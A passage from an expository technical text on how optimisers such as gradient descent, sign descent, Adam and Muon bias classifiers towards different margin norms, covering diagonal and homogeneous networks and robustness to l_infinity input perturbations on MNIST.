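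In practice, training is probably far from the Frobenius limit. The approximation by a gradient step holds only if the normalised singular values are still small after being multiplied by 485. With the default ε, this requires the gradient to fall to roughly 10^(−10), a thousandth of ε. Even then, as with Adam, the direction of the weights would change only slowly. For the logistic loss, the theorem also requires a very small step size. At the default settings, η can be at most about 8 × 10^(−10) if no input has a Frobenius norm above 1. The condition for the exponential loss does not involve ε, so this restriction may come from the method of proof and not from Muon.

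One can recover the spectral margin by increasing the number of iterations during training. *From Spectral to Frobenius* proves this for the cubic polynomial with exponential loss, no momentum, a fixed ε and step sizes proportional to 1/t. The number of iterations at step t is

2 log(t + 2)/log(3/2),

rounded up. This is 35 after a thousand steps and 69 after a million. With such step sizes, the gradient shrinks no faster than about 1/t. Each cubic iteration multiplies a small singular value by nearly 3/2, so this many iterations can make up for a factor of t², which is more than enough. The remaining gap in the spectral margin shrinks like 1/log t. In an experiment on five small datasets with ε = 0.1, this version stayed close to exact spectral descent for 300,000 steps, while a version with three iterations per step favoured the Frobenius margin.

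The proven remedy for Muon's own polynomial is less practical because it needs a growing number of iterations and an ε that changes at every step with the gradient's norm and a random number. Whether a fixed positive ε can work with that polynomial remains open.

### How architecture changes the bias

The choice of norm does not determine the classifier on its own. A diagonal linear network computes w·x like any linear classifier, but it stores each weight as a difference of squares, w_j = a_j² − b_j², and trains a and b. It can represent exactly the same classifiers as before. Gradient descent still favours parameters with a small l_2 norm, but the parameters are now a and b, and

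a_j² + b_j² ≥ |a_j² − b_j²| = |w_j|, with equality when a_j or b_j is zero,

so the smallest value of ‖a‖_2² + ‖b‖_2² for a given w is ‖w‖_1.

A small l_2 norm of the parameters therefore means a small l_1 norm of the classifier. For the points z1 = (4, 1) and z2 = (1, 2), gradient descent on w itself approaches (1, 2). If all entries of a and b start at the same positive value, gradient descent on the diagonal network with very small steps approaches (1, 3), the same limit as coordinate descent.

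Tsilivis and colleagues used this to obtain an l_1 bias under l_infinity attacks without coordinate descent. They prove that the margin problem for the diagonal network under attack has the same optimal value as the l_1 problem for w. In their experiments on synthetic data with few training examples, gradient descent on the diagonal network generalised much better under attack than gradient descent on w, and its advantage was similar to that of coordinate descent.

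The same argument applies to other optimisers. Steepest descent under l_p is biased towards a small sum of |a_j|^p + |b_j|^p, and the smallest such sum for a given w is Σ|w_j|^(p/2). The network therefore turns a bias towards small l_p norm in its parameters into a bias towards small l_(p/2) norm in w. At p = 4 this is the l_2 bias that gradient descent has on an ordinary linear classifier. At p = infinity, p/2 is also infinite, so sign descent keeps its l_infinity bias.

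The starting values matter as well. With infinitesimal steps from a_j = b_j = α, let S_j be the accumulated negative partial derivative of the loss with respect to w_j. Gradient descent then gives a_j = αe^(2S_j) and b_j = αe^(−2S_j), so

w_j = α²(e^(4S_j) − e^(−4S_j)).

While S_j is small, w_j is about 8α²S_j, so the weights grow in proportion to the accumulated gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent. Once S_j is large, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which favours a few large weights. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) explain in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* that with squared loss, training stops at finite weights, and α moves the solution between an l_1 and an l_2 bias. On separable data, the weights eventually become large relative to any α, so the l_1 bias comes to dominate, though a large α delays this.

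Jacobs and colleagues also point out that depth greatly affects training near zero, though it does not affect which w solves the l_infinity margin problem. If each w_j is a product of D parameters, minimising the largest parameter magnitude gives ‖w‖_∞^(1/D), which ranks every w in the same order as ‖w‖_∞ does. Suppose all D parameters equal 0.001 and the loss has slope −1 in w_j. Gradient descent moves each parameter at a speed equal to the product of the others, so it needs 6.9 units of time to reach 1 at depth 2 and 999 at depth 3. Sign descent moves each parameter at speed 1 and needs just under one unit at either depth. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that this faster movement away from zero helps explain why Adam often does better than gradient descent in fine-tuning, where step sizes are small. They also find that depth affects how sparse the solution is, which the l_infinity margin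 does not explain.

### Margins in homogeneous networks

A diagonal network is the simplest example of a homogeneous network, one whose output is multiplied by c^D when all its weights are multiplied by c > 0. The degree D is 2 for the difference of squares. Networks built from layers of ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for an input u, are also homogeneous if they have no intercepts, and D is then the number of layers with trained weights. For a network with weights θ and output f(x; θ), the margin is

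min_i y_i f(x_i; θ) / ‖θ‖^D.

Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe (2025), in *Flavors of Margin*, studied steepest descent on such networks with exponential loss and infinitesimal steps. They replaced the smallest score in the margin with log(1/L), where L is the total loss. This makes the margin smooth and changes its numerator by at most log n. They proved that once L is below 1, which implies that the network makes no training errors, the smoothed margin never decreases.

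Their proof compares how fast its numerator and denominator grow. Let G be the gradient's dual norm. The weights move at speed G, so ‖θ‖^D grows at a relative rate of at most DG/‖θ‖. The loss falls at rate G², so log(1/L) grows at a relative rate of

G² / (L log(1/L)).

Homogeneity implies that the inner product of θ with the negative gradient is D times the sum of e^(−u_i)u_i, where u_i is the score on example i. Every score is at least log(1/L), so the inner product is at least D·L·log(1/L). By Hölder's inequality, it is also at most ‖θ‖G. The numerator therefore grows at a relative rate of at least DG/‖θ‖. The denominator grows no faster than this, so the margin cannot fall.

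A margin that never falls may still not reach its maximum. To describe the limit of training, Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe consider minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to every score being at least 1. At a stationary point of this problem, also called a KKT point, the gradient of ½‖θ‖² equals a combination of the gradients of the scores, with non-negative coefficients that are zero for every example scoring above 1. They prove that any limit direction of training is stationary in this sense if the squared norm is smooth, as it is for l_p with 2 ≤ p < infinity. For other norms, including those of coordinate descent and sign descent, they prove only a weaker form of stationarity. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024), a revision of their preprint under its original date, proves full stationarity for every norm, including the spectral one.

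For a linear classifier, a stationary point of the margin problem is always a global optimum because the problem is convex, but for a network it may not be. The diagonal network on the two points has a stationary point at w = (0, 1), with a_2 = 1 and all other parameters zero. Its l_1 margin is 1, while the largest possible is 1.75. This point is not even a local optimum, because increasing a_1 slightly lets a_2 shrink enough to reduce the total norm while both scores stay at least 1. But if a_1 and b_1 start at exactly zero, their partial derivatives are zero, so gradient descent never moves them and training ends in this direction. Almost any other start avoids the problem here, but in a large network there is usually no way to tell how good a stationary point is.

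### Adam and Muon on networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended the result to optimisers with momentum. The margin is defined using the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon with exact orthogonalisation, and the l_infinity norm of all the weights for Adam with ε = 0. Both methods approximate steepest descent as the step sizes shrink, because momentum then closely follows the gradient in the entries that are large enough to matter.

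In practice, Muon often trains only the weight matrices, while Adam trains the remaining parameters. Gronich and Vardi show that this combination also leads to a stationary point, for the norm

max{(η_A/η_M) × largest spectral norm of any matrix, largest absolute value of any other parameter},

where η_A and η_M are the two base step sizes. For a single optimiser, the overall step size does not enter the margin. Here the ratio of the two step sizes is part of the norm, so changing it can change the classifier that training approaches.

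The assumptions are stronger than those for plain steepest descent. Gronich and Vardi assume, but do not prove, that the weights converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin. The step sizes must have an infinite sum but shrink faster than t^(1/D − 1), which is 1/√t when D = 2. The network must be smooth in its weights, which rules out ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones. The proof works for ReLU networks if the inputs to the units eventually stop changing sign, but this does not appear to happen in the experiments. The results for Muon need exact orthogonalisation, so they do not cover the approximation practitioners use.

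To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish even digits from odd ones in 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss reached 10^(−8). Gradient descent reached the largest l_2 margin, Signum and Adam the largest l_infinity margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLU units. The direction of the weights changed little in the second half of training, which supports the assumption that it converges, at least over that period.

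A larger margin does not necessarily mean better predictions. Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs labelled by a smaller, sparse network, a task that should suit coordinate descent. More of the coordinate descent runs generalised well, but these were not always the runs with the largest l_1 margins. In other runs, the researchers used gradient descent until the network made no training errors, then switched to coordinate descent. If the late growth of the l_1 margin were the main cause of better accuracy, this switch should have recovered most of the benefit, but it helped only marginally compared with using coordinate descent throughout. Early training, which the margin theorems do not describe, therefore seems to matter more on this task.

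### Networks under attack

In their paper on adversarial training with linear classifiers, Tsilivis and colleagues also compared gradient descent with sign descent on neural networks under l_infinity attacks. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no intercepts to distinguish the digits 2 and 7 on small subsets of MNIST. Without attacks, the two optimisers generalised about equally well. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2, sign descent's test accuracy under attack was 4.11 percentage points higher on average over three runs. Both methods had reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so the difference came from the solutions they found. Test accuracy under attack also declined late in training with gradient descent, but not with sign descent.

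The linear theory does not predict this ordering. For a linear classifier, the optimiser that matches an l_infinity attack is coordinate descent, and sign descent is further from it than gradient descent is. Keeping the largest weight small also does not obviously protect a network with one hidden layer. An attack of size ε can change the network's output by at most ε times the sum, over the hidden units, of the absolute value of the unit's output weight times the l_1 norm of its input weights. This sum can be large even when the largest weight is small, if many weights have that size. Tsilivis and colleagues expected only that the two optimisers would reach different solutions.

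With convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the order reversed. Gradient descent generalised better than sign descent under attack, and its lead grew with stronger attacks and fewer training examples. Tsilivis and colleagues compare this to the diagonal network, where a change of architecture alone gives gradient descent a different bias. But the convolutional networks also had intercepts, so they were not homogeneous, and they classified all ten digits instead of two, so the reversal could come partly from the task. The experiments, with three runs per setting, show that the choice of optimiser can affect a network's robustness but do not give a rule for choosing the norm.
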